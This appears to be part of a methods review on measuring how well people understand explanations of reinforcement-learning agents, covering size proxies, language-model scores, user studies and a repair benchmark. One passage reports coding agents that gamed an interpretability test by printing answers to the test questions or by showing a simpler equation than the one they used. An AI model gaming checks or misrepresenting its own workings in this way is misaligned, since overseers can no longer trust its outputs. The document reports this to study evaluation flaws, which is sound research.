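Recruiting people to read explanations is slow and expensive, and asking them to compare hundreds of decision trees is impractical. Researchers therefore often use size as a proxy for comprehensibility, because a program can quickly measure an explanation's size. Ringer and Tokic, for example, count a tree's leaves after each round of pruning. The count is the same whoever does it, but using it to estimate comprehensibility assumes that people understand smaller explanations more easily.

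### What to count

The table lists the usual proxies. Its last column shows how they apply to the delivery robot's tree that tests the battery first and then the parcel.

| Size proxy | Definition | Robot's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Tests plus leaves | 5 |
| Depth | Tests on the longest path to a leaf | 2 |
| Rules | If-then statements (in a tree, one per leaf) | 3 |
| Conditions per rule | Average number of tests in a rule | 1.7 |
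| Features used | Different inputs that appear anywhere | 2 |
| Non-zero weights | Weights other than zero in a linear policy or network | Does not apply |

The counts depend on how the policy is written and which nodes the evaluator includes. "Deliver if the battery is at least 30% and there is a parcel, otherwise recharge" describes the same policy with one rule and a default. An evaluator who excludes leaves will count two nodes instead of five.

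A tree's size also depends on the training settings. Ringer and Tokic's settings allowed their tree for the simple task CartPole to grow much larger than necessary. Their training method doesn't penalise unnecessary splits, so two neighbouring leaves can lead to the same action. Merging such leaves makes the tree smaller without changing any decision, and an evaluator should do this before measuring the tree's size.

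### Rosenfeld's four metrics

The four metrics in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) are D (difference in performance), R (number of rules), F (number of features) and S (stability), and none of them requires participants.

R lowers a model's performance score by a penalty,

penalty = λ × max(0, number of rules − c),

where c is the number of rules allowed for free and λ is the price of each further rule. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, five rules cost 0.02, so a classifier with an accuracy of 0.955 would score 0.935. F uses the same formula with features in place of rules, and Rosenfeld suggests that a c of around seven might suit both. The penalty for S is λ × (1 − similarity), where the similarity between explanations could be a Jaccard index.

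D is the loss in performance that the designer can accept or refuse in exchange for transparency. In Rosenfeld's example, an opaque model detects cancer with 99.5% accuracy and a transparent one with 95.5%. Using the opaque model makes sense only if the designer is unwilling to give up four percentage points of accuracy for transparency.

For agents, λ has to be in units of reward, and its value can determine which explanation scores higher. Ringer and Tokic pruned their continuous LunarLander tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, which lowered its return by about 30 points. The small tree scores higher if λ is above about 0.03 per leaf, and the large one if it is below. The formula provides no basis for choosing between these values. It also adds the same penalty for going from 1,005 leaves to 1,006 as for going from 5 to 6, although a reader would probably notice only the second change.

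Rosenfeld argues that user studies can suffer from confirmation bias, because people may be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't match the model. This is a good reason to measure fidelity separately, but a weak reason to measure comprehensibility by counting rules instead of studying users. Rosenfeld acknowledges that the preference for fewer rules is an assumption and recommends user studies to set λ.

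### Working out one decision or reading the whole policy

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, considers a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A tree can have a great many nodes but only short paths, so Lipton distinguishes between the work needed for one prediction and the size of the whole model. The two can rank policies in opposite orders:

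| | Balanced tree with 1,023 nodes | Linear policy with 8 inputs and 4 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Working out one action | 9 comparisons | 32 multiplications, 28 additions and 3 comparisons |
| Reading the whole policy | 511 tests and 512 leaves | 32 weights in four lines |

For each action, the linear policy multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. Every decision requires all 32 multiplications, while a reader of the tree only has to follow one branch.

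An operator who wants to know why the robot recharged a minute ago needs to follow only one path, but an inspector who wants to know whether it ever delivers below 10% battery has to check every path that such a state could take. The inspector's question isn't easy to answer from four lines of weights either, because the answer depends on all the combinations of the other seven inputs.

The work needed to follow one decision also depends on the state distribution. Suppose a tree settles 90% of the robot's states with one test and needs seven tests for the rest. The average is 1.6 tests, which makes the tree look easy to follow, but the rare states may be the ones the inspector cares about. An evaluator should report the longest path along with the average.

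Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself and that a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Inference time and bytes

Kohler and colleagues turned the two readings into measurements that work for different types of policy. They trained about 40,000 small policies, including linear policies, decision trees and smaller networks, to imitate neural networks. They then "unfolded" each policy into step-by-step code with every multiplication, addition and comparison written out. They used the time this code takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

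Unfolding makes the comparison fairer because software libraries run a neural network as a few highly optimised matrix operations. Without unfolding, a network might finish sooner than a tree that needs much less computation.

Trees did better than neural networks on inference time, but small networks could do better than trees on size. For example, a network with 8 inputs, two hidden layers of 4 units and 4 outputs needs 64 multiplications per decision, while the 1,023-node tree needs only nine comparisons. However, the network unfolds into about a dozen lines, and the tree into more than a thousand.

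No type of policy gave the best trade-off between these proxies and performance on every task. For example, neural networks did best on LunarLander and trees did best on the video game Pong. This is a good reason to measure policies instead of assuming that trees are always the most readable, but the result depends on how well the proxies reflect comprehensibility.

Both proxies rely too much on the assumption that what is simple for a computer is simple for a person. A processor multiplies two decimals almost as quickly as it compares them, but a person with a pencil takes far longer to multiply them. Inference time therefore probably understates how much easier a tree is for a person to follow. Size in bytes can even increase as code becomes clearer, for example when a variable is renamed from "x1" to "battery_charge". Unfolding also removes loops, so an easily read two-line instruction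 to repeat one command for each of 20 robots becomes 20 lines.

Kohler and colleagues also compared their proxies with the time needed for formal verification, in which a program proves that a policy has some property throughout a range of states. Slower and larger policies took longer to verify. However, the test covered only linear policies and neural networks, so it can't show whether time or size better indicates the comprehensibility of trees, where the two proxies disagree most. Verification time also measures a computer's work, as both proxies do, so their agreement is weak evidence about how well people understand a policy.

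### Language models as readers

Counting nodes ignores what a policy means. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, instead test whether a language model can explain a program well enough for another to rebuild it:

1. One model reads the program and explains it in everyday language. Its instructions forbid programming jargon and line-by-line descriptions.
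2. Another model checks for jargon, and asks for a new explanation if it finds any.
3. A third model writes a program from the explanation alone. It makes five attempts, and only the best one counts.
4. The evaluator compares the behaviour of the rebuilt program with that of the original.

The LINT score (short for "LLM-based interpretability") of a set of programs is the average similarity over the set. The score depends only on what the programs do, although Kohler and colleagues describe this work as using perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model.

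Bashir and colleagues tested LINT on programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game. They made some programs harder to read by adding lines that don't affect play. In the table, "same action" is the agreement rate, and "same result" is the share of ten opponents against which both programs get the same outcome (win, draw or loss).

| Programs and measure | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
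|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a computer, same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Written by a computer, same result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Written by people, same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Written by people, same result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The scores fall as expected, but they need a baseline. Bashir and colleagues also compared each computer-written program with another picked at random from the same set, and the two chose the same action 73.3% of the time. The 0.732 in the table therefore means that the rebuilt programs matched the originals no better than randomly picked programs did.

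This experiment also can't show that LINT is better than a size proxy, because the useless lines made the programs longer, so a line count would have ranked them in the same order.

A smaller experiment with ten programming problems is more informative. The language models rebuilt every ordinary solution and none of the obscure ones, which came from a contest for unreadable code. For listing the subsets of a set, the obscure solution has four lines and the ordinary one thirteen. The shorter program is much harder to read, which LINT detects, whereas a line count would rate it as easier.

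Bashir and colleagues didn't compare the scores with human readers' judgements. They warn that a language model may have more information about strategy games than a beginner does, or less about an unusual programming language. The score also depends on the model. They used GPT-4, and a current model might rebuild some of the programs that GPT-4 couldn't, although those programs would be no clearer to people.

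They also advise against training a system to maximise LINT, and a later project, *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), shows what can go wrong. It looks for a score that works across types of model, because tree depth and the number of coefficients don't. A language model is shown the printed form of a fitted model and asked questions about it. For instance, given y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, it might have to work out the prediction for x₀ = 2 with the other inputs at zero, which is 5.97. All 200 tests are on models that predict numbers from tables of data, rather than on policies.

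Singh and colleagues then had coding agents invent new types of model that would predict well and pass the tests. Some of these models printed answers to the test questions. They scored well on the 43 tests available during development but much worse on 157 held-back tests. Others printed a simpler equation than the one they used to make predictions, so the printout was easy to follow but only approximated the model. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score reflects what people can understand.

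A language model can also predict well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers with and without explanations. On several datasets, the models' predictions matched the classifier's output more than 70% of the time when they were given only the task and the class names. Adding explanations usually improved the predictions only slightly.

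To prevent this kind of guessing, Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1". The best-scoring explanation then only revealed which name belonged to which label and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Their experiments used fairly small language models without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may differ for stronger models.

The same problem would affect tests of agents. Almost any language model told that the robot has 5% battery will guess that it recharges, regardless of the explanation. Poché and colleagues recommend including many cases where the classifier is wrong, which for an agent could mean states where it acts unexpectedly. They also recommend using several language models and tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge.

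### What user studies support

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested a size proxy. They counted the operations a classifier performs on one input, which came to 17 for a path through five levels of a tree and 32 for a path through ten. They then asked 1,000 people to work out the classifier's answer by hand, and to say what it would be after a small change to the input. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a basic arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time.

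| Classifier | Correct on the original input | Correct after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

People took longer when there were more operations. Their accuracy clearly fell with more operations only for trees, although the claim in the paper's abstract is more general. Slack and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with 900 people, in which more complex rule sets slowed readers but had no significant effect on their accuracy. The evidence therefore supports size more strongly as a proxy for effort than as a proxy for correct understanding.

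The advantage of trees is probably real but hard to attribute to size. Participants saw each tree drawn as a diagram and the other classifiers laid out as arithmetic worksheets, so the format may have mattered too. The language model in Singh and colleagues' tests did slightly better with linear regression (0.69) than with a type of tree limited to eight leaves (0.66). The tasks differed, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about using a language model in place of human readers.

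These results also concern only single decisions. Slack and colleagues did not ask participants to describe a whole classifier, so their study provides little evidence about whether node counts or bytes predict how well people understand an entire policy.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, found that people had no general preference for shorter rules. They showed 390 people pairs of rules, usually one short and one long, about poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, films and quality of life in cities, and collected nearly 3,000 judgements. In two of the four subjects, people tended to prefer the longer rules.

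Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model, but their experiments measured plausibility, meaning how readily people accept it. The preference for longer rules therefore doesn't show that longer rules are easier to understand. They connect this preference with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a more general one that includes it. If that is the cause, extra conditions could make a wrong explanation more convincing. A designer who wants people to notice an agent's faults should not treat the preference as a reason to write longer rules.

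### Meaningful features

Counting nodes or rules treats all features alike. Fürnkranz and colleagues give examples of rules that predict a high quality of life in a city. People gave a high rating to a rule based on whether the city has hosted the Summer Olympics, and a low rating to one based on whether it has at least one record made there and at least 22 companies or organisations. The low-rated rule also has an extra condition, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the features. Still, a reader can see why hosting the Olympics might matter, and would struggle to see why a record made there would.

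Lipton likewise notes that a model can't be understood part by part if its inputs have no clear meaning. For an agent that plays Pong from the screen, a tree might test the brightness of pixel 3,812. A slightly larger tree that tests whether the ball is above the paddle would be far more useful to most readers. Ringer and Tokic accept that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one, and say user studies are still needed to validate their use of leaf count as a measure of comprehensibility.

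*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on this idea by training trees on meaningful features of the state. Its trees can also make oblique tests, which combine several features, such as whether the ball is higher than the paddle. A tree that can only compare one feature at a time with a fixed number needs many tests to approximate this. The paper reports that its trees perform as well as the networks they imitate, and that people can explain and edit the trees.

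Oblique tests complicate node counting because a test that combines eight features still counts as one node. Bashir and colleagues expect small oblique trees with few inputs to be readable, but not deep ones with many inputs. An evaluator comparing oblique trees with ordinary trees should count the non-zero weights in each test as well as the nodes.

Rosenfeld allows a constructed feature, such as an edge in an image, to count as a single feature if the intended user understands it as well as they understand the original features. This is sensible, but it requires the evaluator to know something about the user before counting features.

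### Saliency maps and video

Size in bytes is almost useless for measuring how comprehensible a visual explanation is. A saliency map for an 84-by-84-pixel screen contains 7,056 scores whether it highlights one ball or scatters bright dots everywhere, so both maps take up the same space uncompressed. Compression would make their sizes differ, but a uniformly grey map, which highlights nothing, would then be the smallest.

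Doubling a video's height and width quadruples the number of pixels, but the viewer may learn nothing more about the agent. A shorter clip takes less time to watch but may leave out what happened before the agent's decision, which could make the behaviour harder to understand.

Other counts make more sense for saliency maps and video. For a saliency map, an evaluator could report how many separate objects it takes to account for 90% of the total score, and for video, the number of clips and their total length. These figures measure how much a person has to look at, but not whether the person will recognise the highlighted object or work out from three clips what the agent will do in a fourth situation.

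## Testing comprehensibility with people

An evaluator has to ask operators questions to find out whether those who read a decision tree know when the delivery robot will recharge. Counting the tree's nodes can't show this. Researchers rarely run such tests. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) notes that only 16 of the 74 papers in Milani and colleagues' survey included a user study.

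Studies with people often ask only for their opinions of the explanations. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object that researchers call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it helped them do anything. They propose using tasks with right and wrong answers instead. These tasks give better evidence than ratings, but people can do well at each of them without understanding the agent.

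### What to ask people

The simplest test is to ask people whether they feel they understand an explanation. Participants typically rate their agreement with statements about the explanation on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The ratings show whether people like an explanation, which affects whether they will use it, but an explanation with no content can also get a high rating.

People can be as satisfied with an empty explanation as with a useful one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) showed this in a study of 189 people that didn't involve reinforcement learning. Participants had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security. After each of ten practice cases, a third of them received a useful explanation, a third received an empty one that added no new information, and a third received none. Everyone then solved ten test cases without help.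 People given empty explanations did no better than people given none. Those given useful explanations made smaller errors than those given empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied.

Asking people to predict the agent's next action measures simulatability directly, and the evaluator can check the answer by running the agent. Gyevnar and Towers warn that the answer may be easy to guess, since always naming the agent's most common action can be enough for a high score. The explanation also can't mention the action, which rules out natural sentences such as "the robot recharges because its battery is low". In a task that takes hundreds of steps, knowing the next action may reveal little about what the agent is trying to do.

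If the explanation is a surrogate, the evaluator also has to decide whether the correct answer is the surrogate's action or the agent's. Qian and colleagues showed 50 people four states from Ms. Pacman along with a decision tree, and asked them to work out the action. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action, whether or not the agent would have done the same. The test therefore measures whether people can follow the tree, which they can do by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing what the numbers mean. The participants could hardly have known what they meant, because the tree's inputs are 16 unnamed features computed by a neural network.

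Participants then rated their trust in the tree. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves comprehensibility and trust, but they had no comparison group and give the results only as charts. It is also unclear whether participants could have answered the four questions with the tree as published. The questions list values, mostly in the thousands, for features 2, 4 and 12, while the paper's worked example follows the tree through features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08.

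To identify an agent's goal, people have to understand its behaviour over a longer period. The evaluator trains several agents in the same environment with different rewards, shows people an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and asks which goal it is pursuing. The evaluator knows the correct answer because they chose the reward. The drawbacks are that the evaluator has to train several agents and that people may guess the goal from a superficial clue. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking about sub-goals, such as "reach the charger". These would be more useful to a developer, but an agent's true sub-goal can't be determined objectively, so someone has to label the states by hand.

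Evaluators can also ask participants what change to the state would alter the agent's action. Participants choose from a list or edit the state themselves, and the evaluator runs the agent on the changed state. Participants may find a suitable change through common sense, without using the explanation. The task is also unsuitable for comparing counterfactuals with other kinds of explanation, because a counterfactual usually contains the answer.

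An evaluator can time people on any of these tasks. A quick correct answer suggests that the explanation took little effort to use, but guessing is even faster, so response time means little without accuracy. Response time is also very noisy, according to Gyevnar and Towers.

Finding or repairing a fault is the most demanding task and the closest to what developers do, but people can still succeed at it without understanding the explanation. Someone who guesses which of two agents is faulty will be right half the time, and a developer can sometimes repair an agent by retraining it with standard settings, without learning what was wrong.

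Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that gets no explanation. That group's score shows how well people do with guessing and common sense alone. The evaluator still has to check that the explanation doesn't give away the answer, because the comparison doesn't rule that out.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues used goal identification to compare four explainers. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time. Each agent had its own reward:

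- Eat dots: 1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 for each pill and each ghost.
- Survive: 0.5 for each time step without losing a life.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for each time step alive, so the best strategy is to die quickly.

Two of the explainers concern the agent's future. Dataset Similarity Explanation plays a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training, and TRD Summarisation describes the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps, in text and a chart. The other two concern only the next action. Optimal Action Description states the action in words, and SARFA uses a saliency map to show what influenced it.

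The researchers recruited 100 people online. For each explainer, participants answered four questions by choosing one of the four goals and rating their confidence. They then rated the explainer as a whole on three scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the results, with guessing for comparison.

| Explainer | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 correct | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
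|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | 53.0% | 44 | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | 34.9% | 9 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | 28.7% | 8 | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 22.5% | 5 | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| Guessing | 25% | 5 | – | – | – |

Each percentage is based on 400 answers, so the standard error under guessing is about 2 points. The scores for Optimal Action Description and SARFA are consistent with guessing.

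With TRD Summarisation, participants identified the agents' goals better than chance overall, mainly because they recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time. They did little better than chance on the other three goals. Only the life-losing agent received negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. With Optimal Action Description, accuracy similarly peaked at 46.5%, for the survival goal. Part of that accuracy comes from a preference for the answer "survive", which participants chose in 144 of 400 cases. If they had chosen it equally often for every agent, they would have been right 36% of the time when it was correct.

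With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen that matter for a given goal differ between people and neural networks.

Dataset Similarity Explanation was the only explainer that did well on all four goals, with scores from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. It was also the only one that showed the agent playing. The study had no group that watched ordinary footage of the agent, so the advantage may come from seeing the agent play instead of from how the explainer chooses its clips. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that Optimal Action Description, which describes the next action, could serve as a no-explanation baseline. Compared with it, TRD Summarisation scored 6 points higher and SARFA 6 points lower.

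Ratings would have been a poor way to choose between the explainers. TRD Summarisation had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest ratings on all three scales. People who used Optimal Action Description did little better than chance, yet its rating for understanding was almost as high as that of Dataset Similarity Explanation.

Participants were also overconfident. They felt confident or very confident about 220 of their 400 answers with Optimal Action Description, but only 28% of those were correct. With SARFA, they felt this confident about 188 answers, and 24% of those were correct. Towers and colleagues report that accuracy with Optimal Action Description fell as confidence rose, but that pattern depends on the extremes of the scale, which include only nine "very unconfident" answers. Between the extremes, accuracy was about 29% at every level.

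With Dataset Similarity Explanation, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, so confidence can indicate accuracy when the explanation is informative. If an explanation contains no usable clue to the goal, everyone is guessing, and their confidence can't reflect differences in knowledge. Worryingly, many people felt confident even with such explanations.

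Towers and colleagues list several things they would change. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and having only four questions per explainer made the results sensitive to individual mistakes. The survey checked comprehension at the start but had no attention checks later. The agents sometimes played badly, which may have hidden their goals. The median participant also took only 14 minutes to learn about four explainers and answer 16 questions. The results therefore describe how lay people do when they first see these explanations, and an engineer who used one every day might do much better.

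### How other studies compare

Towers and colleagues say that two earlier studies agree with theirs. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people which of two rewards an agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent. After exclusions, 127 people judged motorway-driving agents and 159 judged Pacman agents. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) asked 81 people which object in the game mattered most to each of three Pacman agents. Some saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL, others saw ones from an older method by Olson and colleagues, and a control group saw none.

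Olson and colleagues tested their own method in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). They asked 60 participants to identify which of two agents playing Space Invaders was faulty. The faulty agent couldn't see its own ship but scored about as well as the normal one.

| Study | Question | Guessing | Without the explanation | With it |
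|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septon and colleagues | Which reward matters more? (one close pair) | 33% | 18% to 26% | 44% to 55% |
| Huber and colleagues | Which object matters most? | 20% | 27% | 55% |
| Olson and colleagues | Which agent is faulty? | 50% | 57% | 90% |

These results are more encouraging than those of Towers and colleagues, partly because the explanations came closer to stating the answer. Septon and colleagues used reward decomposition, which draws a bar for each reward the agent expects. People asked which reward matters more can compare the bars, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. People with reward decomposition also saw still images, while people without it saw videos.

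Reward decomposition improved accuracy on both tasks, but on the motorway task confidence and satisfaction were the same in every group. Understanding and satisfaction diverged more in Huber and colleagues' study, where the control group understood the agents least but rated its satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for people who saw Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals. People who saw GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals understood the agents best but were no more satisfied than the control group. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the counterfactuals, which also take effort to interpret.

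All three studies show that an explanation can improve people's answers without improving their ratings. Towers and colleagues say all three found poor performance despite high confidence, but this overstates the agreement. Huber and colleagues measured satisfaction, not confidence, and both earlier studies compared average ratings between groups, which can't show whether the confident people were the ones who were wrong. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also found better answers without much better ratings, in a study with 20 people. Its summaries helped participants answer questions about how several agents coordinate, but they showed only a limited preference for the summaries, possibly because the alternative looked like a familiar flowchart.

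Understanding one aspect of an agent may also not help people judge another. Huber and colleagues asked participants which agent they would choose to score more points or to survive longer, and the counterfactuals made no difference to their choices. Choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score many points by eating ghosts, though people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

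*GANterfactual-RL* excluded participants in a way that weakens its main result. The study recruited 30 people for each group and removed anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals, gave nonsensical answers or finished much faster than average. All 30 people in the control group remained, but only 23 in the GANterfactual-RL group. The control group had no counterfactuals to ignore, so the rule may have removed careless people from the GANterfactual-RL group but left them in the control group. That could account for some of the difference in scores.

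In the Space Invaders study, participants watched both agents play and guessed which was faulty. They then examined 20 explanations, saw a chart of their own answers and guessed again. With Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals, the number of correct guesses rose from 17 to 27 out of 30. Practice is unlikely to explain the rise, because another 30 people who went through the same steps with a simpler kind of counterfactual did not improve. They saw the most similar recorded state in which the agent acted differently, and their correct guesses fell from 19 to 14, which could be chance. Even so, all 60 participants said they found the explanations useful.

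Participants could identify the faulty agent without understanding why it acted as it did. Its ship did not move in any of the counterfactuals, so they only had to notice which object stayed the same. 60% of people named the exact fault, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. Huber and colleagues later ran the agents on counterfactuals from this method and found that the agents took the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases. An explanation can therefore help people find a particular fault even if most of its claims about the agent's actions are false.

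Performance and ratings did agree in *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), but the study had only eight participants, all experienced players of strategy games. The explanation was a graph of how the numbers of different units affect each other in the game MicroRTS. Participants made 8 correct predictions out of 8 about what would happen next with the graph, compared with 4 out of 8 with SHAP values and access to earlier states. Their average ratings of the graph were mostly above 4 out of 5.

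If each person made one prediction under each condition, four people did better with the graph and nobody did worse. That would happen by chance one time in 16, and Zhang and colleagues rightly call the study exploratory. One participant had trouble interpreting a loop in the graph until the experimenter explained it. Finding such problems is useful for improving the explanation, but a score obtained with help doesn't measure what people can understand by themselves.

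### Repairing a broken agent

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a test based on repair in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*. They note that the debugging tasks of Gyevnar and Towers ask people to predict what an agent will do, but never to fix it. Their proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, works as follows:

1. The evaluator breaks an agent by making a known change to its training code or environment.
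2. A language model that can write and run code takes the role of the developer. It receives the source code, the agent's parameters and one explainer with its documentation.
3. The model tries to repair the agent. It can run the explainer repeatedly with different settings, change the code and retrain the agent.
4. A separate program, which the model can't alter, measures how well the repaired agent performs.

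The repair score is

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken),

where P is the agent's performance on its task. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. Suppose a healthy delivery robot delivers 60 parcels a day and a broken one delivers 20. If the model gets it back to 50, the score is 0.75.

The model also attempts each repair without an explainer, because a good programmer can often find a fault without help. If it reaches 44 parcels this way, it scores 0.6, and the explainer gets credit only for the 0.15 difference between the two scores. Rachum and colleagues cite ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark in which none of the explanation methods tested helped a language model predict another model's behaviour better than it could with no explanation. They also plan to estimate an upper limit by giving the model a description of the fault.

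They expect some explainers to do harm by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. A score with a minimum of 0 would hide a repair that made the agent worse, so they also plan to report the score without that minimum.

The planned faults include a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes the agent shortsighted, and a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. In another, an agent that learned to cool a data centre in summer has to work in winter. A capable model may notice the discount factor as soon as it reads the code, and if it scores 0.95 without an explainer, no explainer can add more than 0.05. The winter case looks more promising as a test because the code contains no error to find.

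EvalXRL is a design with no results yet. Rachum and colleagues leave the pilot to a follow-up paper, which doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

It is doubtful that the language model can stand in for a person. Rachum and colleagues call their benchmark a filter, not a substitute for human studies. They argue that a method that doesn't help a language model is unlikely to help a person, though one that helps the model may still not help people. The first claim seems too strong for visual explanations. An engineer might see at once from a short clip that a robot keeps circling its charger, while a model that receives the clip as a series of frames might miss it. An explanation made up of thousands of numbers could instead help a model, which can analyse them with a program, but not a person, who can't take them in.

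Rachum and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether language models can stand in for people. De Bona and colleagues (2024) found that the models could reproduce people's conclusions about explanations, but Gao and colleagues (2025) warn that models don't always behave as people do. Rachum and colleagues propose interviewing about 12 experienced programmers to see whether they agree with the model's results. That would be a useful start, but 12 people are too few to check each combination of explainer and fault.

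A better argument for the benchmark is that coding models now do some of this debugging themselves. If a company uses them to maintain its agents, the repair score measures what the company wants to know, and no person needs to understand the explanation. In that case, the score measures how useful the explanation is to a model rather than how well people understand it.

### A protocol for a small study

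1. **Choose a task that matches the purpose.** An inspector who needs to know what the delivery robot does at low battery should predict its action in such states, with "deliver" and "recharge" correct equally often. A developer should look for a fault that the evaluator has planted. Run the agent to get the correct answers, and check that the explanation doesn't state them.

2. **Include a group without the explanation.** Assign people to groups at random, and show everyone the same states and the same footage of the agent. If ratings matter, add a group that receives an empty explanation, to see how much of the rating comes from receiving any explanation at all.

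3. **Check comprehension before the task and attention during it.** Septon and colleagues let people continue only after they had answered every question in a quiz correctly, and later excluded those who failed an attention check. Decide on the rules for excluding people in advance, and use only rules that can apply equally to every group.

4. **Calculate the sample size from the smallest difference that would matter.** Suppose 50% of people answer correctly without the explanation and each person answers one question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 90 people per group. For a rise to 60% it needs about 390. Asking more questions per person helps, but answers from the same person aren't independent. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 20 people gave 400 judgements about what a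 language model's training had rewarded, and the researchers used a test that treats every judgement as independent. If the correlation between one person's answers were only 0.1, those 400 judgements would be worth about 138 independent ones.

5. **Report performance and ratings separately.** For performance, give each group's accuracy with a margin of error, the score expected from guessing, and the results for each type of question. For confidence, give the accuracy at each level, so that readers can see how often people were sure and wrong. Don't average ratings and accuracy into one score, because a popular explanation that teaches people nothing could then beat a useful one that they dislike.

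## Interpreting scores that conflict

An evaluator who tests several explainers on the delivery robot may find that one scores highest for fidelity, another for stability and a third for comprehensibility to users. Small differences in scores can reorder a ranking by chance, so it helps to check whether the measures really disagree before choosing an explainer.

### Whether measures rank explainers alike

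Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same items. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks.

XRL-Bench makes this comparison possible because Xiong and colleagues scored the same seven explainers on every measure, including AIM (masking the top features), PGI (adding noise to them) and RIS (stability). In Cart Pole the explainers rank as follows, with 1 the best:

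| Explainer | AIM | PGI | d (AIM − PGI) | d² | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 1 | 6 | −5 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepSHAP | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GradientSHAP | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SARFA | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Perturbation saliency | 5 | 7 | −2 | 4 | 7 |
| TabularLIME | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

The squared differences add up to 44, so the correlation between AIM and PGI is 1 − (6 × 44)/(7 × 48) = 0.21. The same calculation for the other pairs and environments, with tied explainers sharing the average rank, gives:

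| Pair | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Flappy Bird | Dunk City Dynasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM and PGI | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| AIM and RIS | 0.64 | 0.90 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| PGI and RIS | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.18 | −0.07 |

AIM and PGI are both supposed to measure fidelity, but they don't agree well in any of the four environments. In Cart Pole, PGI ranks the explainers much more like the stability measure than like AIM. In Lunar Lander, AIM is closest to stability, and in the other two environments none of the three measures agree. PGI does agree with PGU, the noise test on unimportant features, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96 in all four environments. A paper that reports PGI and PGU as separate evidence for fidelity is therefore close to reporting the same evidence twice.

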